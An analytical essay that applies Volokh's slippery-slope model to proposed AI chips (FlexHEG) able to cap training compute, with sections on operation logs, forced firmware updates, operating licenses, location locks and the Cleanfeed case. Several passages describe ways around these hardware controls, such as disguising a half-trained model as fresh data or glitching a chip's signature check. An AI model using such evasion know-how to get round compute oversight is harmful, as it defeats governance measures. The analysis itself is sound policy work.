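# Slippery slope arguments against building control infrastructure, and when they hold for AI chips that cap training compute

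## Slippery slope arguments and chips that can cap AI training

A slippery slope argument is an objection to a first step on the ground that it makes a worse later step more likely. People often make this argument against modest measures in debates over gun registration, abortion law and limits on speech, and they also make it about computer hardware.

Companies train large AI models on specialized chips, often many thousands at once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes fitting those chips with a mechanism that could, among other things, block any training run above a set size. Its premise is that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear technology. If it does, rival states may want to hold one another to a limit without revealing the details of their AI programs, and a chip that applies the limit locally would let them do so.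 The slippery slope objection is that the controls would expand beyond this limit. Even someone who welcomes the limit may fear a world in which every powerful chip contains a device for blocking computations. Whoever controls the device could later lower the limit until it applies to small developers, demand to know what each customer is computing, or shut out a company that has fallen from favor.

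Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, the engineers who made the proposal, raised this worry themselves. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), they noted that compulsory rule updates could serve as "a ratchet to implement arbitrarily intrusive rules". In 2025, they conceded that a global regime for controlling computation would have significant potential for abuse.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, rejects built-in disabling devices. Its graphics processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", writes Reber in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Much of the company's case, however, is about security rather than a slippery slope. Nvidia argues that such switches create single points of failure, which would make them a bad idea even if no government ever went on to demand further controls. Engineers can demonstrate a security flaw through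 testing, whereas a slippery slope argument needs evidence about what people will do later.

### Steps A and B

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) calls the proposed measure A and the feared later measure B. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which A, which you might find appealing, ends up "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about decision B", which you oppose.

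That makes the argument a claim about a difference. Write P(B | A) for the probability of B if A goes ahead, and P(B | not A) for its probability if A fails. An opponent of A has to show that P(B | A) is appreciably larger than P(B | not A). Showing that B would be terrible does nothing toward this. Nor does showing that B is likely, since a government may be heading for B with or without A. (How big a difference should outweigh the good that A does is a further question.)

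Under Volokh's definition, the risk of a slippery slope depends on whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line where you would. People who dislike slippery slope arguments often answer that A and B are different things, and that a sensible society can permit one and forbid the other. This answer looks unusually strong for compute caps, because the line between a limit of 10^26 operations and a limit of 10^24 is about as sharp as a legal line can be, and nobody would cross it by accident. But the fact that people could draw the line there is weak evidence that they will. A need only move a minority of voters toward B for B to pass, if that minority holds the balance.

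Someone making a purely logical slippery slope argument claims that the reason given for A is equally a reason for B, so accepting A commits you to B. A good distinction between A and B refutes this argument. For example, someone who supports a cap because very large training runs carry unusual dangers can easily explain why the same reason does not justify monitoring a hospital's image analysis. A causal slippery slope argument is a prediction that A will change the conditions under which other people decide about B, such as what B costs or what voters regard as normal. That prediction can be correct even when the distinction between A and B is sound.

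Volokh's main example is gun registration, which does not imply confiscation but might make it more likely in six ways. For example, voters might come to see gun ownership as a privilege granted by the state, or registration might discourage people from buying guns and so shrink the bloc of voters who would resist confiscation. Volokh finds only two of the six fairly plausible: the police would know which houses to search, and the register might supply the legal grounds for searching them. Listing mechanisms and judging how plausible each one is is also a good way to assess arguments about chips, because calling something a slippery slope doesn't specify a mechanism, and a list of mechanisms usually contains some weak ones. Logical similarity belongs on the list because people and courts reason by analogy, but it is only one of several possible causes.

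Volokh also describes a world in which slopes would be rare. Its voters and legislators are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics, and have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one favorite point on the scale from no control to total control and likes other points less the farther they are from it. In that world, a B that is unpopular today stays unpopular tomorrow whether or not A passes. Real voters have little time for politics and rely on rules of thumb, and many slopes work through these limits. Passing A can also make B less likely, since a moderate cap might satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded a harsh one. If enough swing voters oppose a beneficial A because they fear B, A fails, and Volokh calls this loss the slippery slope inefficiency.

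### Control infrastructure and function creep

Control infrastructure means equipment, software and institutions that let someone monitor, restrict or disable what others do. Gun registers and chips with blocking hardware are examples. A legislature can quickly repeal the statute behind them, but unlike a speech restriction, they leave something behind, such as a database or several million chips that can still block their users.

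Function creep is the spread of a system to purposes beyond those it was introduced for. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it more precisely as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The proper activity is, roughly, what the system is for. The change is transformative because the system ends up doing something different in kind, and imperceptible because each step looked like more of the same. Koops notes that the term is pejorative, and that people use it to argue that a seemingly gradual change was really a qualitative one and needs the public debate it never got.

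An essay from the AI Now Institute criticizes this way of talking for treating creep as an exception. It argues that the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so we should expect repurposing as part of their normal operation. The chips are some evidence for this view. Their designers advertise flexibility as a virtue, reasonably, since nobody knows which rules AI will need in ten years.

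Slippery slopes and function creep overlap, but they are not the same. If governments held an open vote and cut a cap from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, that would be a slippery slope but not function creep, because the chips would still do their original job, only more strictly, and the change would be easy to see. If officials began to withhold computing permissions from firms that owed back taxes, the system would have a new purpose, and Koops's term would fit. Anyone who argues against the chips should say which of these outcomes they have in mind, because evidence for one may be worthless for the other.

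### How a chip could cap a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. At half that speed, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 10,000 chips would need about four months. So a rule about 10^26 operations would in practice apply to organizations that run thousands of chips.

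Lawmakers already use training-compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both thresholds relied on figures that developers reported themselves. A compute cap would go further than either threshold by prohibiting training runs above a set amount.

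Compute appeals to regulators because it requires physical chips, which governments can count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and frontier models use more of it over time. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade. At that rate, a cap set at ten times the compute of today's largest run would start to restrict training in less than two years.

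Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues designed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) to enforce such rules. The AI chip and its memory sit inside a secure enclosure that can detect intrusion, for example through a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical resistance changes when a drill or probe breaks it. After a breach, the electronics wipe the secret keys stored inside. In stricter versions, they also blow a large number of microscopic fuses on the chip, permanently disabling it. The 2025 design by Petrie and colleagues keeps this self-destruct circuit separate from everything else so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

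The same enclosure holds a guarantee processor, an auxiliary processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can access the data and instructions going in and out, and can encrypt, sign or block them. The plan is to publish its full design so that wary buyers and rival governments can audit it.

Counting is the hard part. A big training run spreads over thousands of chips, and no single guarantee processor sees all of it. Petrie and Aarne deal with this by making a log travel with the data:

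1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The guarantee processor then creates a new session identifier for the chip and sets its operation count to zero.
2. While the chip works, the guarantee processor keeps a running count of local operations, for instance by reading the chip's performance counters.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists every session that has contributed so far and the count for each.
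4. The receiving processor merges the incoming log with its own. It adds any session it did not have, and for a session already on the list it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The training compute behind any piece of data is the sum of n(s) over all sessions s in the log, where n(s) is the highest count recorded for that session. A single running total could count some operations twice. Suppose chip X performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip Y, which performs 1,000 more and sends its answer back. If each message carried only one total, Y would send back 3,000 and X would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. The log lists X at 2,000 and Y at 1,000, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The log would take up only about 30 megabytes even for a million sources.

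An operator might try to evade the cap by removing a half-trained model from the system and bringing it back disguised as new training data, with no record of its earlier training. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defenses. An auditor can inspect incoming data and vouch for it, identifying it by its hash, a short digital fingerprint. Or the guarantee processor can reject outside data until a set time after its hash was first recorded. In their example, with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, an operator trying to reach 10^27 FLOP in stages would need ten restarts and at least 30 months.

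Once the count exists, blocking an oversized run is simple. Before the AI chip combines intermediate results from other chips, the guarantee processor adds up the operations that produced them and compares the total with the threshold. If the total would exceed the threshold, the processor withholds its permission. An interlock stops the chip from executing anything without that permission, so the instruction doesn't run. This stops the oversized run without harming the chip.

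Fixing the threshold permanently at the factory would remove most of the slippery slope worry. But FlexHEG chips accept updates, and the designers want to ensure that owners install them. One suggestion is for the guarantee processor to block the chip unless it receives new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. In a variant, the chip needs an expiring license that specifies a minimum firmware version, and it stops working if the license runs out or the firmware is too old. Expiry gives a distant authority power over the chip even if the owner intercepts and discards a "stop" message, because the owner cannot forge the signature on the new firmware or license that the chip needs to keep running.

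The guarantee processor enforces an updatable list of rules, called a ruleset, and a new ruleset also needs cryptographic signatures from enough approvers before it takes effect. The processor hashes the new firmware, checks each signature against a list of authorized signers, ignores duplicates, and accepts the update once it has k valid signatures out of a possible n. Petrie and Aarne add that changing a parameter within a preset range might need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system, and that an update could change how later updates are approved. The threshold of a compute cap would presumably be such a parameter. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^24 would require k signatures and a wait of at most one license period, but no new chips or visits to a data center.

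### Proving what happened and preventing it

Chips can enforce a cap by preventing any training run that exceeds it, but a government might only want them to verify how much compute was used. For verification, the guarantee processor signs a receipt stating, for example, that a certain model took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train. The operator can show this receipt to a regulator or a foreign government without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If the receipts together account for a data center's entire capacity, they can also prove that no run above the threshold took place there. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the design's most distinctive advantages in international governance, where no inspector has everyone's trust.

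Enforcement can be less intrusive than verification in one respect, because a chip that blocks oversized runs locally does not need to report anything to anyone. It also works against people who do not care about being punished afterward. The danger is that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices", as Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025. They argue that chips that only verify would give states no coercive power that states do not already have. That seems right about the chips themselves, but it seems to slightly understate how states could use them. A government can make receipts compulsory and prosecute any operator who fails to produce one, and good receipts make the prosecution easier.

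How easily a verification chip could be turned into one that caps training depends on its hardware. The two functions need similar software, and the designers expect that a device able to check a claim locally could probably also enforce a rule about it. The physical requirements differ more. For verification, the enclosure only has to show afterward that someone tampered with it, and updates can be voluntary because the receipt states which rules it covers. Enforcement needs an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gets through, a way to stop the chip's work, and a way to force updates. Without those parts, turning a verification chip into a reliable capping chip would require new hardware, but if the manufacturer included them "for flexibility", a signed update might be enough.

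The option between the two is what the designers call a binding commitment, where an owner voluntarily locks its chips to a rule for a fixed period and proves to others that it has done so. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the option furthest from enforcement, which would put the equipment outside the computing cluster. Taps on the cables between the cluster and the outside world would record hashes of everything passing through, and an auditor could later demand the matching data to be checked in a secure facility.

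### Operating licenses and connection limits

Some proposals replace the counting with an operating license, which lets a chip perform some or all work only while it holds a signed, unexpired permission. One scheme that Ansari describes would reduce a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance when the license lapses. Intel has similarly sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and each block shuts down a piece of essential circuitry when its allowance runs out. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

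Licenses are cruder than a compute cap and raise a greater slippery slope concern. A ruleset would ordinarily be the same for everyone, so an authority that used it to hurt one company would hurt the rest as well, whereas it could grant a license to one company and withhold it from another. The FlexHEG designers acknowledge that requiring a license for all of a chip's work is in effect a remote off-switch. Abuse would also be harder to document, because an issued license is evidence that it was granted, but proving that an authority has refused to issue one is technically difficult.

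Connection limits restrict how fast chips can communicate with each other. Frontier training depends on very fast communication among a great many chips, so a limit might let each chip exchange data at full speed with a fixed group of approved partners and only slowly with everything else. One proposal sets the outside limit below 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 for the H100's fast link. Such a limit applies regardless of what the owner computes, and a university with a few dozen chips might never notice it. For that reason, the FlexHEG designers also consider it as a baseline ruleset, a minimum of computation that a chip would always allow, even after its license had expired.

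### What exists in late 2026

No government could impose a FlexHEG cap today, because the necessary chips do not exist. In April 2026, Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms and placed on-chip operation counting and hardware off-switches among those that still require research and lack working prototypes. Ansari rated connection limits built into chips lower still, as speculative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) likewise describes full chip-native governance as not yet available for most hardware.

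Parts of the design already exist. The H100 has counters that track floating-point operations, but they were intended for debugging and firmware can access them, so they are weak evidence against a determined cheat. The chip also holds keys fused in at the factory, checks its firmware's signature at startup, and can attest to its own state. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that, in attestation on secure processors of this general kind, the hardware hashes each layer of trusted software as it loads, then signs the results with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, so an outsider can check what is running. This all depends on the chip's secrets staying secret. According to Ansari, attestation on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover work spread across many chips, which excludes the training runs a cap would target.

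Petrie and colleagues described an effort in 2024 to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. They offered it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet their own security requirements.

The hardware and bills that drew attention in 2026 address problems related to capping training compute, but not the cap itself. In September Nvidia presented Sentry, which can quarantine AI agents within milliseconds when they cross a security boundary (Lacsina, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*). Sentry acts on software agents as they work and does not limit the size of a training run. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published the same month, examines checking roughly where a chip is as a way to catch smuggling. In Congress, a bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security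 order the throttling or full shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Such orders would not require a special chip, because shutdowns can happen at many levels (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*), and someone can always cut the power to a single chip or a whole data center.

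A true compute cap is years off. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier. Their total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. Changing the firmware on existing chips would be quicker, but the cap would be easier to defeat.

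Since the technology is still in the future, A could mean several things: paying for the research, requiring verification hardware in new chips, or switching on a cap. The 2025 proposal sketches a path that connects them. Companies first adopt secure computing to protect their models from theft. Governments then require it for certain exports. Later, perhaps after a frightening incident, the same systems spread to most large data centers and are used to check training runs for an international agreement. Petrie and colleagues present this scenario as hopeful, but an opponent could use the same scenario as a warning. Both sides would still have to explain why one step should make the next more likely.

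A cap on AI training built into chips might lead to further restrictions in five ways. Once the chips are in place, a restriction that would have required a new generation of hardware needs only official approval. Agencies and companies that have spent money on control equipment have a reason to look for further uses for it. People come to judge each new restriction against the controls they already live with. The first decision sets a precedent that courts, legislators and other countries can cite or copy. And if developers find ways around the cap, officials who want it to work will feel pressure to lower the threshold, cover more chips or monitor more closely.

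## Lower cost of the next step

A compute cap could make harsher controls more likely without changing anyone's opinion of them. Some people oppose a harsh rule only because it would cost too much, and the hardware that enforces a cap might already perform most of the functions the harsh rule requires. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope and illustrates it with an imaginary vote on street cameras.

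### The street cameras

A city is considering putting video cameras on its street lamps. Under plan A, the police record over the tapes every day and have no face-recognition software. Under plan B, they keep every recording and run face recognition on it. If cost didn't matter, 20 percent of voters would want no cameras, 20 percent would want A but not B, and 60 percent would want B but accept A. But thousands of cameras are expensive, so 30 percent of the second and third groups would vote against either plan.

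Volokh assumes that a change needs about 55 percent support to get through, since legislatures have built-in brakes. The votes then go as follows:

1. If someone proposes B at the start, 70 percent of the third group votes for it. That is only 42 percent of all voters, so B fails.
2. If someone proposes A, it attracts 70 percent of both groups, or 14 + 42 = 56 percent, and passes.
3. A few years later, someone proposes B again. The city already owns the cameras, so nobody in the third group objects to the price any more, and B passes with 60 percent.

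The result depends on the 18 percent of voters who like B but thought the cameras too expensive. Their first choice is no cameras, but once the city has spent the money, they prefer B to A because they want as much surveillance for it as possible. Volokh calls this a multi-peaked preference, meaning that they prefer both ends of the scale to the middle. If everyone's preferences were single-peaked, A could be stable. For example, if 30 percent wanted no cameras, 40 percent wanted A and 30 percent wanted B, the middle group could vote with B's supporters to install the cameras, and later with the opponents of cameras to block B.

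In the original example, the 14 percent who voted for A and dislike B helped bring about the outcome they like least. They cannot easily undo it, since removing the cameras would not get the city its money back.

The slope exists only if the share of the second and third groups that objects to the price, c, falls within a certain range. A gets 80(1 − c) percent of the vote, and B, if proposed immediately, gets 60(1 − c) percent. If a proposal needs 55 percent to pass, A passes when c is below about 31 percent, and an immediate proposal of B fails when c is above about 8 percent. The city would have adopted B anyway if c were below this range, and would never buy the cameras if c were above it. Volokh's 30 percent is just below the upper limit.

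### Fixed costs and running costs

Let v be what B is worth to a particular voter, F its fixed cost (the one-time expense of buying and installing equipment) and r its running cost. Before A, this voter supports B if

v > F + r.

Once A has paid for the equipment, the voter supports B if

v > r.

So A changes the votes of people for whom v lies between r and F + r, and nobody else's. (Strictly, once A is in place, v and r stand for what B adds to A.)

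Few pairs of measures share all their equipment. A city that has already bought cameras still needs software for face recognition, and perhaps sharper cameras. If A covers only part of B's fixed cost, S, the condition becomes v > (F − S) + r, and the argument is weaker the smaller S is. S should exclude anything that someone would have bought without A.

These costs need not be financial. Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a first step would give the government. A gun register mainly provides information. In *Slippery Slope June*, a serialized version of his article on The Volokh Conspiracy, he adds that the register helps most if a later ban is narrow, such as one covering a single type of gun or only residents of public housing. Experience matters because new programs go wrong at first, and voters who expect problems may oppose an ambitious program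 until a small one has run for a few years. Petrie and colleagues, the engineers behind FlexHEG, hope for similar learning from early deployments, which would let people fix major flaws and build trust. That could also make the system easier to expand, which is a reason for concern if you oppose a wider one.

Lowering the cost of B does not get it passed when most people object to it on principle. Suppose instead that 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 35 percent want only A and 45 percent want B, and that 30 percent of the last two groups again object to the price. A still passes with 56 percent, but B then fails with 45 percent, even if it is free. Volokh accepts that voters in some places would reject a handgun ban however cheap and lawful its enforcement became.

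The argument also fails when most of B's cost is running cost. If the police need hundreds of officers to sort out false matches, they need them whether or not the city already owns cameras. And it fails when the equipment would have been there anyway, for instance because shopkeepers had already covered the street with cameras the police could use.

### "We can stop later"

Volokh argues that accepting A can turn a majority against B into a minority. In his example, 58 percent of voters oppose B at the start, but 18 of those 58 points come from people who object only to the price. Supporters of A who expect to stop there are relying on these voters, who will change sides once the city has paid for the cameras, leaving 40 percent opposed. This is his answer to the common reply that a society can safely accept A because it will be just as capable of rejecting B tomorrow as it is today.

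With chips, the decision may be made by the people who approve a new ruleset or the body that issues operating licenses, rather than by voters. Volokh thinks his analysis may carry over to administrative decisions, though he does not examine them closely. An agency will rarely worry about the price of chips it does not buy, but it has to consider whether manufacturers can build what it demands, how long they will take, and whether a court will uphold the demand. A first step can reduce these difficulties too.

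### Cleanfeed and Newzbin2

Confiscation eventually followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. A British case about internet filtering is better evidence, because the judge wrote down his reasons.

In 2004 the British internet provider BT adopted Cleanfeed, a filter that blocked its customers' access to images of child abuse. According to McIntyre's *Newzbin2* (2011), a blog post by an Irish legal scholar, it was obvious even then that copyright holders might want to use the filter. In a briefing to LINX, an association of network operators, a BT director said that BT would "simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend Cleanfeed became too great. He also thought that copyright holders were unlikely to sue BT.

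Seven years later, six Hollywood studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a website that helped people find pirated films on Usenet, an old system of online discussion groups. The studios had won a case in 2010 against the company behind the original site, Newzbin, but the almost identical Newzbin2 soon appeared at the same address. Nobody knew who ran it, and it seemed to have moved abroad. Since the studios could not reach its operators, they used a section of British copyright law that allows blocking orders against internet providers. They designed their request around Cleanfeed, which BT already owned. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011), a report from the Society for Computers and Law, reproduces the draft order, which asked BT to block a list of addresses that the studios would supply and stated that BT could comply by using Cleanfeed.

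Mr Justice Arnold granted the injunction on July 28, 2011. In the passage McIntyre quotes, he reasoned that the order merely required BT to use "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose". He noted that BT accepted this was feasible and had not suggested that the cost was excessive. This is close to the condition v > r, because BT had paid the fixed cost of the filter years earlier for another reason, and the court had to consider only the cost of applying it to one more site. According to a published summary of *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, BT had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems and could not now deny it.

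Cleanfeed also made it legally easier to impose blocking on BT. McIntyre argues that it deprived BT of two possible defenses: that there was no clear legal basis for imposing a blocking system, and that BT's obligations would be unclear. A film industry representative said the studios had targeted BT because it was the largest provider and already had the technology.

The slope is steeper here than with the street cameras, where Volokh's voters pay for whatever they vote for. The studios wanted B but paid only for their own lawyers, not for B's fixed or running costs. Arnold left BT to pay for carrying out the order, on the ground that it profits from a service the pirates use. A government that tightened a rule on AI chips would be in a similar position to the studios, since the chips' owners would bear most of the cost of complying.

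BT had also relied on being able to stop later, but that decision turned out to belong to a judge. McIntyre calls it unrealistic to think that BT could switch off its filter unilaterally. After 2011, BT could hardly have escaped a court order by announcing that it would stop blocking child abuse images.

McIntyre's claim that function creep was "inevitable" once Cleanfeed had proved the concept seems too strong. The law on injunctions existed regardless of what BT had built, and SCL reports that the studios regarded the BT case as a test and meant to pursue all the other significant providers. By 2012 record companies were seeking orders against several providers over another file-sharing site. A British court might well have ordered a provider to block a site even if Cleanfeed had never existed. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the filter helped to determine whom the studios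 sued first, and removed the arguments about cost and feasibility that a provider without one could have made. Whether the 2011 ruling then made later orders easier, including those that the jeweler Cartier won over trademarks, is a question about precedent.

### What a cap would already have paid for

A chip that enforces a compute cap would need five parts that a later rule could reuse: an identity key, an operation meter, a license check, an update channel and a secure enclosure. The identity key is a stored secret that lets the chip sign messages in a way no other chip can imitate.

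Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working version would cost an outside team $10 million to $100 million. They guess that a 1 to 2 percent increase in the cost of a data center would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, and perhaps 5 percent if regulations required it. Building a cap would mean paying these costs once. The share of each feared step's cost that this would cover varies a good deal.

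| Feared step | Parts it could take over from the cap | Still to build or invent |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | All five | Nothing in the chip, but more auditing of incoming data |
| Location lock | Identity key, license check, update channel, enclosure | Servers at known places, and a reliable way to convert signal delays into distances |
| Remote shutdown of one owner's chips | Identity key, license check, enclosure | A register of who owns which chip |
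| Rules on what may be trained | Identity key, license check, update channel, enclosure | A verified record of each computation, and software that recognizes forbidden training |

Lowering the threshold takes the least work, because it changes only one number. A cap of 10^24 operations would affect anyone who could run 100 H100 chips for about four months, rather than only those who could run 10,000. The running cost would rise, because many more operators would be near the cap and face audits or delays for their training data. The rule would also achieve less, because 100 chips without the mechanism are much easier to find than 10,000. Petrie and colleagues concede that determined people will always find some such chips, so their system could govern only the most compute-intensive work. For most officials, then, lowering the threshold reduces v and raises r, which makes v > r less likely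 to hold even though F has vanished.

Remote shutdown takes almost no extra work once a license scheme has one common security measure, which is to name the chip each license is for. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, this stops an owner from buying one license and copying it onto a thousand chips. The issuer also signs each license and gives it a higher number than the last, so that nobody can reuse an old one. Because each license names a chip, the issuer can decide separately whether to license each chip. To shut down a particular company, the issuer would also need to know which chips the company owns, and enforcing the cap might require collecting that information too. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions of their system would need occasional physical inspections, and that inspectors would need a register of chip owners and locations. Both the naming of chips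 and the register would be there to make the cap hard to evade, even if nobody planned to use them to punish unpopular companies.

How easily the issuer could single anyone out depends heavily on the cap's design. If the cap uses the same ruleset for every chip and licenses are not specific to a device, the issuer would first have to introduce individual licenses. That might take only a software update, but the change would be visible, and approvers could refuse to sign it.

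Rules on what people may train would need the most new work. A government might want to forbid reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successes) above a certain scale, or to require particular safety tests. The meter in a capped chip is little help with this, because it keeps only one count for each chip that contributed to a result. To identify a training method, the system would need a record of which operations the chips performed, in what order and on what data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this record would grow by about 10 kilobytes per second for each chip. That is 1 gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. A million chips would produce 10 gigabytes per second, faster than a solid-state drive can write, so the chips would have to share the checking.

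They estimate that it would take about 20 person-years to create a language for describing computations and a system to verify the descriptions, and another 4 to build tools that translate ordinary programs into it. Basic checks would take 4 more, and exploring sophisticated ones, such as detecting reinforcement learning, would take at least 10. A few dozen person-years is not much for a government or a large chip company, but the result might not be reliable. Software that classifies computations by their general pattern will sometimes flag permitted work, and an owner who knows the test can keep altering a forbidden run until it passes. Some rules can't be enforced by checking the computation at all. Petrie and colleagues give the example of looking for security holes in a computer system, where the computation is the same whether the person running it wants to repair the holes or exploit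 them.

So this mechanism most strongly supports fears about small developers and disfavored companies, and least supports fears that governments would use the chips to police the purposes of research.

### Months instead of years

Any government that badly wanted a harsher rule could find $100 million, but the delay in replacing chips would be harder to overcome. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier. If chips needed an update every three months, a rule change would take effect at least 15 times faster. Petrie and colleagues want the update interval to be adjustable so that the authorities could shorten it in a crisis.

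Delay makes a rule less valuable to the people who want it, which lowers v in the model. If the largest training runs keep growing at their recent rate, they will use roughly a thousand times as much compute in five years, so an official who required new hardware today would be writing rules for an industry that is hard to predict. A cap already in place removes the wait.

Delay also gives a short-lived majority time to break up before its restriction takes effect. After a frightening incident, most of a legislature might want to restrict training severely. If the restriction depends on hardware that doesn't exist yet, there is time for an election, several lawsuits and second thoughts before it affects anyone, and chips already in data centers stay unrestricted until they are obsolete. With capped chips, the majority for B would only need to last until the approvers had signed and the next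 update was due. I expect the loss of this delay to matter more than the money saved, although Volokh's example, in which the votes are years apart, leaves it out.

The comparison makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. The estimate for new hardware assumes parts built into the chips. Petrie and Aarne think that if integration is straightforward, a dedicated project could deploy a version within two to four years by updating firmware or attaching components to existing machines. A government without capped chips would probably try that first and accept weaker security. Capped chips would save even less time for rules on training methods, because the update channel is useless until someone has written working software.

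### What existing chips can do

A cap can make the next step easier only if it adds something that step needs and chips lack. If chips already have most of what a shutdown or a location lock needs, S is small and the slippery slope argument is weaker, but the chips are no less worrying.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. In May 2025 he told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that Nvidia had already built in much of what was needed. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips in order to catch smugglers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "potentially infeasible".

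In November 2026 Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports him saying that the company's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster's account is one participant's memory of private conversations, he supports the bill, and the account covers only location. Still, it fits with what the independent experts said, and with Nvidia's December 2025 announcement of a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. CSET is more guarded. It judges that location checks are feasible at a "non-trivial" cost, and that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

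Other parts already exist, including the H100's keys, operation counters and signature check at startup. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might be able to make existing chips seek occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. They expect a determined attacker to get around it, for example by disturbing the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature. But they suggest that limited security of this general kind may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it.

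A government that wanted to harass a law-abiding company at home would gain little from a tamper-proof enclosure, because the company wouldn't try to break into its chips anyway. The government would mainly have to make the manufacturer write and distribute the firmware. The enclosure and the compulsory updates matter far more against owners who would cheat, such as smugglers and foreign states. So a cap would help a government control foreign users more than it would help it harass domestic ones, although it would still spare the government a fight with the manufacturer in the domestic case.

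### Location checks and shutdown

*The Chip Security Act*, a page where the bill's supporters answer objections to it, denies that the bill is a step toward shutting chips down. It argues that location-checking software could not disable a chip or even slow it down, so a chip in the wrong country would keep running as before.

A location check on its own estimates where a chip is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply with its identity key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. The resulting estimate is held on someone else's computer and does not affect whether the chip works.

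A location lock adds that connection. The chip contacts the landmark and enters a restricted mode unless it gets a satisfactory answer. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever runs the landmark could therefore shut down a particular chip, wherever it was, by ignoring its signals. They suggest making the signals anonymous, or letting chips accept answers from landmarks run by several different states.

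Going from a location check to a location lock therefore requires a mechanism in the chip that can stop it from working. A chip with a compute cap already has such a mechanism, but a chip that only reports its location doesn't, so someone would have to add one, at least in firmware. In this respect, a cap with no location check is closer to a location lock than a location check with no cap, though someone would still have to build the landmarks.

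Mistakes also do more harm under a lock than under a check. Internet traffic takes indirect routes and gets held up, so a chip in a permitted location will sometimes answer slowly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a slow answer as a sign that the chip may be somewhere forbidden. Under a checking system, the chip's owner might then get a visit from an inspector, whereas a lock might stop a data center in the middle of a training run. Officials would accept many errors of that kind only if they wanted the lock very much.

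The campaigners also quote wording from the bill under which nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism, such as a kill switch, that hinders a chip's functionality. They say this explicitly forbids kill switches, but it only prevents the act from being read as requiring them. Congress could still require one in another law, and Foster intends to propose something close to it. According to Newsroom America, he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year under which advanced chips would need a license to operate, verified before they could connect.

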